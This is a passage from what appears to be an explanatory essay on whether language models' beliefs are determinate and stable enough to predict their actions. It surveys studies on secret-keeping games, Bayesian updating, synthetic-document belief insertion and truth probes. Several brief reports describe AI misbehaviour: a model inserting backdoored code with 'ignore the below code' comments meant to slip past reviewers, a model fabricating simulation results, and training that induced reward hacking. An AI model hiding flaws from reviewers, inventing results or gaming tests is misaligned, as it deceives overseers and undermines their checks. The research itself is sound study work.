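A simple mistaken rule, backing whichever outcome seems more likely and ignoring the price, would explain much of the betting. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.3 and the market price implies 0.1. A dollar on "yes" has an expected profit of $2, but a model using this rule would bet on "no", the likelier outcome, and lose 22 cents per dollar on average. It would also pick the same side under both kinds of utility, as Pal and colleagues' models usually did. The coin toss could not have exposed this rule, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. A different goal is a less plausible explanation here, since few goals would lead a model to bet against its own beliefs when told to bet in line with them.

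Some models do better. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) describes a pretend market in which Qwen 3 Max Thinking usually staked more when it had a larger advantage, much as the formula for logarithmic utility recommends. However, in the first round of one run it staked the minimum on every question.

An engineer can avoid some of these failures without knowing their cause by having a separate program compare the model's stated confidence with the correct threshold and decide whether to use its answer. The last column of the penalty table shows the results of this method, which would have prevented nearly all of GPT-5-nano's losses. The method is only as reliable as the stated confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that every model it tested was overconfident about succeeding at tasks, and that several leading models became more overconfident as they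 worked through tasks with many steps. On a long task, the program would therefore allow too many actions that were likely to fail, especially towards the end.

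## A guessing game in which the model's secret answer changes

An observer who knows what an agent believes can still mispredict its behaviour if the belief changes before the agent acts. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes using a version of twenty questions. One model picks a secret from a list of ten and answers yes-or-no questions about it, while a second model tries to guess it. In nearly every game, the first model named different secrets at different points. Some models did this even though none of their answers contradicted an earlier one.

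### Asking a copy of the conversation

In one version of the game, the list holds ten numbers drawn from 0 to 99, and in the other it holds ten objects, along with the attributes that count as true of each. Every item has an index from 0 to 9. After each question and answer, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy for the index of its secret item, and discarded the copy. The extra question never appeared in the real game, so it could not affect later answers.

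The main measure is the drift rate, which is the number of times the named index changes divided by the number of turns. For some models, Luo and colleagues could also see the probability of each index. They compared each turn *t* with the one before it using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P_t(*i*) × log(P_t(*i*) / P_{t−1}(*i*))

D is zero if nothing has changed. If a model went from an even split between two indexes to 90% on one of them, D would be 0.37. GPT-4o's average in the number game was 0.66. Finally, another language model checked the answers in each game for contradictions.

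| Model holding the secret | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, objects | Games with a contradiction, numbers | Games with a contradiction, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% | 43% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6, with reasoning | 29% | 11% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 38% | 81% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, with reasoning | 54% | 27% | 29% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% | 0% | 3% |
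| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 71% | 33% | 0% | 2% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a new number after every turn but never contradicted itself. Reasoning usually reduced contradictions but had no consistent effect on drift. Random word choice explains little of this, because the researchers made the models give their most likely answer, except with some of the reasoning versions, where this wasn't possible. All of these models are well behind today's best.

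Suppose the list includes 38 and 62. By turn three, the model has answered that its number is even and above 30, and the copy names 38. By turn ten, the model has added that the number is not a multiple of 5, and the copy names 62. Every answer is true of both numbers, so the conversation shows no sign of the change. An observer who learned at turn three that the secret was 38 would still predict a "yes" to "Is it 38?" at turn ten, but the model would answer "no".

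At a drift rate of 11%, the lowest in the table, the chance of getting from turn three to turn ten without a change is 0.89⁷, or about 44%. At GPT-4o's rate for numbers it is about 2%. (This assumes that a change is equally likely at every turn, which is probably not quite right, since fewer candidates remain as the game goes on.)

### Whether the model ever chose anything

A good reply to all this predates the experiment. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued that a chatbot playing twenty questions never commits to an object. It makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, and when the player gives up, it names something that fits them all. Their evidence is that the chatbot will sometimes name a different object if the player regenerates that last reply. An agent that had thought of an object at the start would name the same one each time.

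Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, applies this reply to Luo and colleagues. Shkolnikov told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and answer only "DONE". A language model's internal state depends only on its fixed weights and the text so far. The text up to that point was the same in every game, so any secret choice would have had to be the same too. But when Shkolnikov later asked for the choice, the answers were spread over all ten options, and they drifted under repeated questioning, as in the guessing game. When the instructions instead stated the secret choice, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9% and the drift almost disappeared.

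*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used another test of whether a model has made a choice. The researchers told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model has a number in mind and answers honestly, its ten probabilities of saying "yes" must add up to 1, even if it picks a different number each time. For 11 of the 17 models the total was below 0.05, which means they claimed to have a number but almost always answered "no", whichever number they were asked about. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.09, close to the correct total, but it scored 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty, so its result with ten looks like an accident.

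Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, offer a proof that a model with no private memory cannot do better. Suppose the conversation so far fits two secrets, and the answer to the next question is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. A model that sees only the conversation has the same probability of saying "yes" whichever secret it is supposed to be keeping, so it cannot be right for both. However, the proof only rules out keeping a secret that could differ from one game to the next. A model that always settled on 38 when it saw a particular list could work out 38 again at every turn and would need no memory. The models in these experiments could have been consistent in this way, but they weren't.

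Giving the model a private memory solves much of the problem. Baldelli and colleagues had models host Hangman and stopped each game after four turns. They then asked separate copies of the model about the word it had revealed and four others that also fitted. Without memory, the four models accepted only the revealed word in 2% to 12% of games. With a short private note, which the software made the model update every turn, they did so in 76% to 100%. Commercial-style memory systems that store and retrieve parts of the conversation did not help, because the secret was never in the conversation.

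The same study includes a more practical case, in which a medical student practises diagnosis on a model playing a patient. Without a note, the models kept to one illness in 2% to 26% of sessions. The note raised this to 96% for the best model but only 18% for the worst. A student could therefore work out the illness correctly by the fourth question and later be told that it was something else.

If the reply is right, as it seems to be for these games, the models had no determinate belief about their secret, rather than a belief that kept changing. The observer's prediction fails either way, but the failure belongs under determinacy, the first of the four conditions in the argument about prediction, rather than stability. An easy remedy is to have the agent write down its choice, which also makes the choice easier for an observer to find.

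The game is also weaker evidence about ordinary beliefs than its title suggests. The folder agent bases its belief that a folder is a copy on facts it can look up again, such as file names and dates, but a secret number depends only on the model's choice. The lesson applies best to plans. If an agent says it has decided which of two backups to keep but doesn't record which, it may not have decided at all, and an observer who relies on the report has no more evidence than the player in Shanahan's game.

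Luo and colleagues also tried to reduce the drift through training. They penalised a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 14B, whenever its probabilities for the ten indexes moved away from those it gave at the start. The drift rate fell from 37% to 14%, but the answers still contained a contradiction in every game. The model had learned to name the same number more often without learning to answer questions as if that number were its secret. This can make prediction worse, because people are more likely to trust a report that stays the same.

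### Bayes' rule and a proper change of mind

Not every change of belief is drift. In the guessing game, the player who asks the questions ought to change its mind after every answer, because each answer is evidence. The player who holds the secret learns nothing about it from being asked. Bayes' rule gives the size of a proper change. The section on the cyberattacks used it in the form of odds, and in terms of probabilities it looks like this:

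P(copy | note) = P(note | copy) × P(copy) / (P(note | copy) × P(copy) + P(note | real) × P(real))

Suppose the folder agent has a credence of 0.95 that a folder is a copy. It opens the folder and finds a note reading "backup, safe to remove". If 60% of copies contain such a note and only 3% of real folders do, its new credence should be:

0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05) = 0.57 / 0.5715 ≈ 0.997

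This crosses the 0.99 threshold, so an observer who knows about the note and trusts the agent to follow Bayes' rule will predict that it will delete the folder.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured how closely models follow the rule. In one example, a speaker is about to name a favourite author, and the model assigns probabilities to Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. The speaker then mentions a preference for "social observers". The model also assigns a probability to that remark coming from a speaker who admires Austen, and another to it coming from one who admires Shakespeare. The expected update is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. The observed update is the change in the logarithm of the model's odds of Austen over Shakespeare. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation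 between expected and observed updates, calculated here over 6,460 such comparisons.

The correlation coefficient rose steadily with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model with 15 billion parameters. But correlation does not measure how far beliefs move, so a model whose beliefs always moved a tenth of the proper distance could still have a coefficient of 1. The slope of the relationship does measure this, and every model's beliefs moved too little. The slope should be 1, but it was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the largest and smallest models in each family.

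That shortfall could easily change a decision. The note is 20 times as likely in a copy as in a real folder, so it should raise the agent's odds that the folder is a copy from 19:1 to 380:1. With a slope of 0.46, the odds would rise only about fourfold, to 76:1, a credence of 0.987. The agent would leave the folder alone, and the observer's prediction would be wrong. But Imran and colleagues studied only models without further training, and they doubt whether the probability of a phrase is a good measure of the beliefs a model acts on.

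Models do much better in more recent tests, provided they can reason. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models play the guesser in twenty questions and identify proteins in an invented world with eight kinds of protein and six experiments. The instructions for the protein task gave every probability needed, so the researchers could calculate the right answer exactly. Without reasoning, all five models updated badly and ended up giving the truth at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal agent that also chose its own experiments.

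With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B's updates in twenty questions stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions, and it matched the ideal agent on the simpler protein task. The harder protein task had no exact solution and required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but could not run one, and it made up the results. Once it could run code, it wrote a proper simulation and nearly matched the ideal agent.

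So reasoning models can apply Bayes' rule when they have the probabilities. An observer of an agent needs more than this, because real evidence comes without probabilities. The model must first judge how likely the evidence was, and Bayes' rule cannot correct a bias in that judgement. Mythos 5 went wrong at this first step when it took genuine security certificates as signs of a simulation.

### The martingale property

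A rational agent should not expect its credence to rise or fall on average. This follows from the law of iterated expectation, which the medical diagnosis tests used to check coherence. Before the folder agent looks for the note, it has a 57% chance of finding it and moving to 0.997, and a 43% chance of finding none and falling to 0.887. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.95, which is its current credence. When the law applies to beliefs over time, mathematicians call it the martingale property, meaning that today's credence equals the expected later credence. So when no evidence arrives, beliefs should not move in any regular direction.

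He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models keep to this as they reason. They had GPT-4o read each piece of reasoning and judge how strongly the text favoured a claim at each step, then fitted a line:

change in credence = β₀ + β₁ × starting credence

The score is β₁, which should be zero. With a score of 0.1, a model that starts at 0.9 moves 0.05 further upwards, on average, than one that starts at 0.4. The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions, which means that reasoning tended to push the models' beliefs further in the direction they already leaned. It averaged 0.04 per step on forecasting questions, where higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, and 0.10 on debates about values.

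Some of this may be style. If a model opens with cautious wording and ends with firm wording, its belief will seem to harden even if its credence never changed. Human readers broadly agreed with GPT-4o's judgements, but they read the same wording and could have been misled in the same way.

This kind of bias is also less harmful to an observer than the drift in the guessing game, because the bias is regular enough that the observer can allow for it.

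In *From Drift to Coherence* (June 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues tried to remove the drift. They had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one conversation, with the earlier answers in view. A model's own answers give it no new information about the question, so its average probability for each option should stay constant. In Llama 3.1 8B, these averages shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then settled.

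One of their remedies is to put a few "seed answers" into the prompt, which the model has given to the same question in separate conversations. The other is training. Let *p*_k be the model's average probabilities for its *k*-th answer from now. The training makes the following as small as possible, averaged over pairs in which *j* comes before *k*:

H(*p*_k, *p*_j)

H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Training treats the later set as fixed and adjusts only the earlier one, so the model learns to start with the probabilities it would otherwise have reached later. Both remedies reduced the drift, and they worked best together.

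The method had mixed effects on the quality of the answers. On a test of common sense, Llama got 78% right when asked once in the normal way, 50% when answering repeatedly without seeds, and 77% with training and five seeds. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.107 with normal questioning, 0.197 with five seeds alone, and 0.067 with seeds and training together. Kim and colleagues warn that their method makes a model's beliefs more stable whether or not those beliefs are true.

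The martingale property may also not make a model's beliefs steady enough to predict from. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6, picks an answer at random in that proportion, and is certain of its pick from then on. In 60% of conversations its later credence in A is 1, and in the rest it is 0. The average is 0.6, so the model satisfies the martingale property, yet in every conversation it has become certain because of a random choice. The property excludes drift in a consistent direction, but an observer of a single agent also has to worry about random drift.

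### Longer conversations

An agent on a long task accumulates a lot of text, and some of it will be relevant to its opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views before and after a task. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 55% of its stated views and Claude 4 Sonnet 25%. Reading political texts without debate had less effect, though Grok 4 still changed 27% of its views.

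The kind of persuasion made little difference to how often the models changed their views. GPT-5 changed 73% of its views when the other model offered information and 66% when it appealed to empathy, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed its views slightly more often in response to empathy. Some of these changes may have been reasonable responses to good arguments, but if the models had mainly been weighing evidence, we would expect information to have been clearly more effective.

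Models also find it harder to stay consistent with their own answers as a game gets longer. In another game, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. It contradicted itself after 75 questions on average. The missing memory, which the researchers blame, can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 73% of games when they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings.

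Bigger models may not solve this. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) wrote questions to which every option was correct, so that a model's skill could not affect the result. They then checked whether the model kept the same belief as the text grew longer. Size alone did not improve consistency. Further training on code and mathematics made models more consistent but also led to more failures of logic.

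Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which the choice of action implied a view. Under persuasion, the models' stated views shifted mostly in the first few rounds and then levelled off, but their actions kept shifting as the conversation went on. An observer who stopped checking once a model's answers had settled would have missed much of the change in its behaviour.

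## Facts inserted by training, and whether the model goes on relying on them

In the experiments so far, researchers had to work out what a model believed before they could check whether it acted on that belief. They can skip the first step by training a belief into the model themselves. They usually choose a false one, so that they can tell it apart from what the model already knew, and then see how much of the model's behaviour follows from it. They also know what caused the change, which they don't when a model's answers drift without new training or evidence.

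### Forty thousand documents about a false claim

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic does this. The researchers write a detailed account of a world in which a false claim is true, for example that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, then plans, writes and revises thousands of them. The researchers train a second model on about 40,000 of these documents, as if they were more of its original training text. The documents are not conversations, so the model never sees an example of answering a user's question about cakes.

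Wang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with multiple-choice and open questions. In their hardest test, they gave it full descriptions of both the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely to be real. The model came to accept a wide range of false claims, but the less plausible a claim was, the less likely the model was to keep accepting it in the hardest test. Anthropic has since begun aligning Claude partly by training it on documents that fit the principles it wants Claude to follow.

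### Three measures of depth

A model might repeat a claim without relying on it for anything else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how deep an inserted belief goes. It tests whether the model uses the claim in tasks that never mention it, whether the model maintains the claim when challenged, and whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for facts it already held.

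Researchers inserted 24 false claims, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B. Some were about events after the model's training data ended (Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS), and others were about earlier events (the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour). The rest were technical errors, either subtle (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) or egregious (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

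The researchers compared document training with two methods that take less compute. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions asserting the claim, and they used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the part of the network that links a subject to a fact about it, so that "the optimal temperature for baking cakes" is linked to 450°F.

| | Prompting | Direct editing | Document training |
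|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in indirect tasks | Yes, except for egregious claims | Mostly not | Yes, except for egregious claims |
| Keeps the claim when challenged | Often not | Mostly not | Yes, except for some egregious claims |
| Ordinary truth probe reads the claim as true | Mostly | Mostly not | Mostly |
| Stricter probe fails to detect that the claim is false | No | No | For all claims about events after the training data and 3 of 5 about events before |

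The next section explains how such probes work. For the stricter one, the researchers inserted 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and trained a probe to tell them apart, testing it each time on a claim left out of its training. The probe may flag a claim as false even if the model believes it, because the invented documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on traces of that.

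Prompting does well on the first measure but badly on the second. An observer who only watched a prompted model do tasks would conclude that it believed the claim, and would then wrongly predict how it would behave once someone argued with it.

With document training, the false belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The probability the model assigned to the false answer before training explained about 60% of the variation in success between claims on most tests. Training on 40,000 paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much less well when a task depended on the claim without asking about it. A model can therefore give the inserted answer when asked and still hardly use it in other tasks.

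### A cake at 450°F

Wang and colleagues class the claim about cakes as egregiously false because recipes everywhere contradict it. When asked directly, a model trained on the documents gives 450°F as the standard temperature.

For the indirect tasks, Slocum and colleagues asked for outputs such as software for a smart oven or safety rules for a commercial kitchen. They also asked for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so the answer depends on the baking temperature, which the question doesn't mention. In their published example of such an estimate, the model reasoned from 450°F.

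The researchers also inserted the same claim into Qwen 3 32B, a model trained to reason at length, and told it to question its own knowledge and look for contradictions. In one example, it reasoned for nearly 1,000 tokens, acknowledged that 350°F was common advice, weighed the two temperatures, and settled on 450°F. Across six inserted claims, the model changed sides partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer, and more thinking time made almost no difference. When a second model spent four turns arguing against a claim, document-trained models often argued back, citing supporting details from the invented world.

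Slocum and colleagues suspect that training in reasoning does not yet reward models for questioning what they firmly believe. If so, future training could change this result. The strongest models they tested, the GPT-4.1 family, held the inserted beliefs at least as firmly as smaller models did, though the GPT-4.1 models are now far behind the best.

### One law for the problem and another for the comparison

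A model may rely on an inserted belief in one setting and reject it in another. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about inverse cube gravity, under which doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The model used this false law to solve a physics problem, but rejected it when shown descriptions of the true and false laws side by side.

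A stranger case involved a model with instructions to hide security holes in the code it wrote. The researchers had trained it on documents claiming that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model then sometimes added these comments, which would have given it away. Yet when asked to compare the two accounts, it nearly always recognised that the claim about reviewers was false. An observer who trusted its answer would not have expected the comments. (Stating the claim in the model's instructions had the same effect, so this behaviour didn't require document training.)

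*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which partly replicates this work, concludes that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies more than crisp beliefs. That seems right for gravity. There may be no answer to whether Haiku believed the inverse cube law, so an observer would need to learn which law it uses in which kind of task.

### Warnings that the model ignores

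Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened only the egregious beliefs, even though the models pointed to it and said no when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found the same effect in documents that flag a claim as false, and Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found it in documents labelled as fiction.

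These models believed documents they had good reason not to trust, which is a problem for Dennett's starting assumption that a system believes what its evidence supports. Someone who knew what the models had read, including the warnings, and assumed they had read it sensibly would have predicted the wrong beliefs.

One change did stop the belief from forming. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which it had instructions to pretend that the claim was true. When they removed the instructions, the model went back to giving the true answer. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

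### Facts that a model gets right every time

Beliefs from ordinary training can also be fragile. In *Illusions of Confidence*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts, so its confidence, measured by how often its answers agreed, was at its maximum. When the researchers added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until the context showed several other agents agreeing on Jacob Palis.

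Xu and colleagues thought a fact might hold up better if the model also knew the facts around it, such as the rest of Viana's career. They wrote about eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts and defined a neighbourhood score:

score = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_m)^(1/*m*)

Here *p* is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and *p*₁ to *p*_m are the corresponding rates for the *m* related questions. Suppose a model always gets the main question right and answers four related questions correctly 100%, 90%, 50% and 40% of the time. The product of these four rates is 0.18, and its fourth root, 0.65, is the score. If the model had answered each of the four correctly 90% of the time, the score would be 0.9. Repeating only the main question would not distinguish the two cases.

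Among the facts that each model had always answered correctly, the table compares the top and bottom 35% by this score. It shows how much accuracy fell after one piece of misleading context, either from other agents in a conversation or from a text such as a blog post or academic paper.

| Model | Other agents, low score | Other agents, high score | Texts, low score | Texts, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
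| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 16.0% | 20.5% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8% | 17.6% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 22.6% | 11.3% | 22.1% | 12.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 11.8% |

Agreement with related facts predicts which answers a model will keep. Losses were a third to a half smaller for high-scoring facts, and the gap did not close in larger models. But the score is a rough guide to any single fact, since models often abandoned even high-scoring ones. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer usually helped. Asking it to reason before answering sometimes made the losses much worse, and raised Qwen3's loss on high-scoring facts from 14.6% to 33.9% when the misleading context was a text.

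Giving way is sometimes reasonable. If several apparently independent agents or an academic paper contradict a model, it has some evidence that it is wrong, and a sensible person might also waver. But this doesn't excuse the model in half of the tests, where the context contained only true statements about the wrong person. For example, a true account of Palis's career is no reason to think that he held Viana's post.

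The score also counts correct answers, which limits its use for prediction. A model that had thoroughly absorbed a false belief, and answered every related question consistently with it, would score zero. To learn whether that belief would last, an observer would have to count agreement with the model's own answer instead of with the truth.

### Which other beliefs should change

Nobody can tell whether a belief has spread as far as it should without knowing how far that is. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody knows this. Suppose engineers edit a model to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. The edit doesn't settle whether both are American, both Canadian, or both something else. If they edit it to believe that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should also conclude that the Apollo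 astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Philosophers have worked on belief revision for decades, and one standard principle is to give up the beliefs that explain least, but there is no agreed theory for identifying those beliefs.

A model's other beliefs also affect what it should conclude from a new fact, so two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same fact. An observer may therefore know exactly which belief has changed and still be unable to tell what this particular model will conclude from it.

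Hase and colleagues got round the problem by building a small artificial world, with 100,000 facts and known links between them, and training a model from scratch on text about it. They could then calculate what an ideal reasoner would conclude after each edit. To see how, suppose that 60% of people who attended a certain architecture school are architects, against 5% of people who went elsewhere. If a model has a credence of 0.9 that Arthur Green attended the school, its credence that he is an architect should be:

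0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.545

If an edit reduces the first credence to 0.05, the second should fall to 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.08.

The edited models learned the new fact every time, but when it should have changed a related answer, they gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. The model was tiny and each edit was a single sentence, so we can infer little from this figure about the best models or about training on documents.

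Document training does better partly because the researchers decide in advance what follows from the inserted fact. For example, their description of the invented world can specify whether an inverse cube law of gravity changes the length of the year, and the documents then repeat the answer. This makes the model's later beliefs easier to predict, at least for whoever wrote the description, but it does not settle the philosophical question.

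Hase and colleagues also suggest that an edit may affect only some of a model's personas. The model that learned to pretend seems to be an example.

### Easier to foresee, and wrong in more places

Suppose an agent believes a false claim that is relevant to ten of its decisions. If it acts on the claim in nine of them, an observer who knows about the belief will predict those nine correctly, but the agent will get them wrong. If it acts on the claim in five, it makes fewer mistakes, but an observer who doesn't know which five will predict only about half the decisions correctly. If it acts on the claim in just one, it gets most decisions right and is easy to predict. An agent's behaviour is therefore hardest to predict when it acts on a belief about half the time, as Haiku did with its belief about gravity.

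Engineers can exploit a false belief that spreads widely. Wang and colleagues trained a model on wrong instructions for several dangerous tasks, including making a poison. When they later tricked it into helping, it almost always gave the wrong instructions. A mistake that enters the training data by accident could spread in the same way, but nobody would have a description of the false beliefs to consult.

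Inserted beliefs also come up where they aren't relevant. In *Believe It or Not*, a model was trained to believe that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had excellent trial results. It then brought up the drug when asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training made this rarer. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a model with 3 billion parameters changed related beliefs as expected but also changed unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model mostly left unrelated beliefs alone, but did not always update related ones to fit the new fact.

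Inserted facts can change how a model behaves as well as what it says. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude games its tests but didn't show it doing so. The models gamed their own tests more or less often, depending on what the documents claimed.

Making a belief resistant to misleading context carries a similar risk. Xu and colleagues taught a model 100 facts it had not known, then trained it to give the same answers whatever text came before the question. Under misleading context, its accuracy on those facts was 60.6%, against 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. But the training does not depend on the facts being true, and Xu and colleagues warn that it could also protect errors from correction.

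Without such protection, an agent on a long task may correct an inserted belief by itself. Wang and colleagues expect that this might happen gradually as the agent keeps encountering outside information, but they did not test it. The correction would be a problem for anyone who had inserted the belief to make the agent easier to predict or monitor. Even though the agent now had the facts right, they would still expect it to act on a belief it no longer held.

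## Reading beliefs from a network's internal activity

An observer who relies on a model's answers and actions can misjudge its beliefs, because the answers may leave out information that the model uses in its decisions, as in the medical diagnosis tests, or because the model may have learned to misreport what it believes. Engineers can also record every number that a network computes while it reads a sentence, and researchers have tried to work out from those numbers what the model believes.

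### What looking inside could add

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) makes the philosophical case for reading a language model's beliefs from its internal activity. Researchers can't pay a model for accurate answers, as economists do with people. But they can reset it to the same state before every question, change any number inside it and observe the effect on its output, which psychologists can't do with a person.

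In their example, a model that interviews job applicants might mark someone down because of race and then give a respectable reason for the decision. Its explanation would not reveal the bias, but its internal activity might.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a network trained to predict text could still keep track of truth as a means of predicting well. They say that doubting this confuses what training rewards with how a network achieves it. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but people still track the truth in many matters because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce. Similarly, a model might continue an encyclopaedia article better if it could tell true claims from false ones. Experiments are needed to show whether any model does this.

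### From labelled sentences to a score

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, which update them. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list at the last token is the one that can reflect the whole sentence. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads this list. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) sets out the usual way to build one:

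1. Collect sentences whose truth nobody disputes. Label the true ones 1 ("Paris is in France") and the false ones 0 ("Penguins can fly").
2. Run each sentence through the model and record the list of numbers at the last token in one layer.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the lists.
4. Run a new sentence through the model and let the probe score it.

In a common version of the probe, researchers first rescale each number by subtracting its average over the training sentences and dividing by its standard deviation. Call the results *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on. The score is:

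score = σ(*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to bring the scores as close as possible to the labels, without changing the language model.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and training gave weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of −0.5. A sentence with *z* = (1.5, −0.5) has a total of 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which σ turns into a score of 0.88, so the probe classifies it as true. A sentence with *z* = (−1, 0.5) has a total of −2 and a score of 0.12. Adding a positive multiple of the weights (2, 1) to any list raises its score, and researchers call the direction of (2, 1) the truth direction.

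*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar probe, with some extra processing, that Bürger and colleagues built for Llama 3 8B, a small model. The probe used activity from layer 12 of 32 to sort new sentences into true and false with 94% accuracy, so the information was available long before the network produced its next word.

Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might infer whether penguins can fly from whatever the network had recorded about penguins, and its success would tell us little about the network. But a simple probe can miss information that the network holds. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes did little better than chance at reading a model's final answer from the activity at a single token of its reasoning, while probes that combined activity from many tokens succeeded. Degrees of belief also may not lie along a straight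 line. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes a small Llama model that read numbers drawn at random and formed an expectation about their source. As that expectation changed, the model's internal activity moved along a curve.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

A successful probe shows that some information is present in the network, but not that the network believes anything. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet to be treated as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

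| Standard | What it requires | A simple check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right about facts the model should know | "Paris is in France" scores high |
| Coherence | The readings agree with one another across negations, combinations and rewordings | "Paris is not in France" scores low |
| Uniformity | One way of reading works for every subject | A probe trained on cities also works on plants |
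| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Editing the representation changes the answers as a change of belief would |

One proposed standard for reading beliefs from a network is accuracy, because a model's true beliefs are supposed to explain why it succeeds at so much. A weaker standard would require only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on bad data might be reasonably mistaken, but it is much harder to test whether a belief is reasonable than whether it is true. Another proposed standard is coherence, which can be tested without knowing the right answers. For example, we can't say whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the scores read from the network for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

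The standards overlap with the conditions in the argument about prediction. If a representation is coherent and uniform, the observer has one definite belief to reason from, and the "use" standard matches the condition that beliefs be used in action. The standards do not include stability. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss requiring a model's beliefs to persist, or to change sensibly, during a conversation, but leave the question open.

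A representation can also do well on one standard and fail another. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave models sequences of symbols from a process that moves between hidden states. Anyone who knows the process can calculate the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. A probe could read these probabilities accurately from the activity of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. But replacing that activity, even all of it at the chosen point in the network, did not shift the model's predictions. The probe was accurately reading something that, as far as the test could show, made no difference to the model's behaviour.

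### Why there was "no lie detector" in 2023

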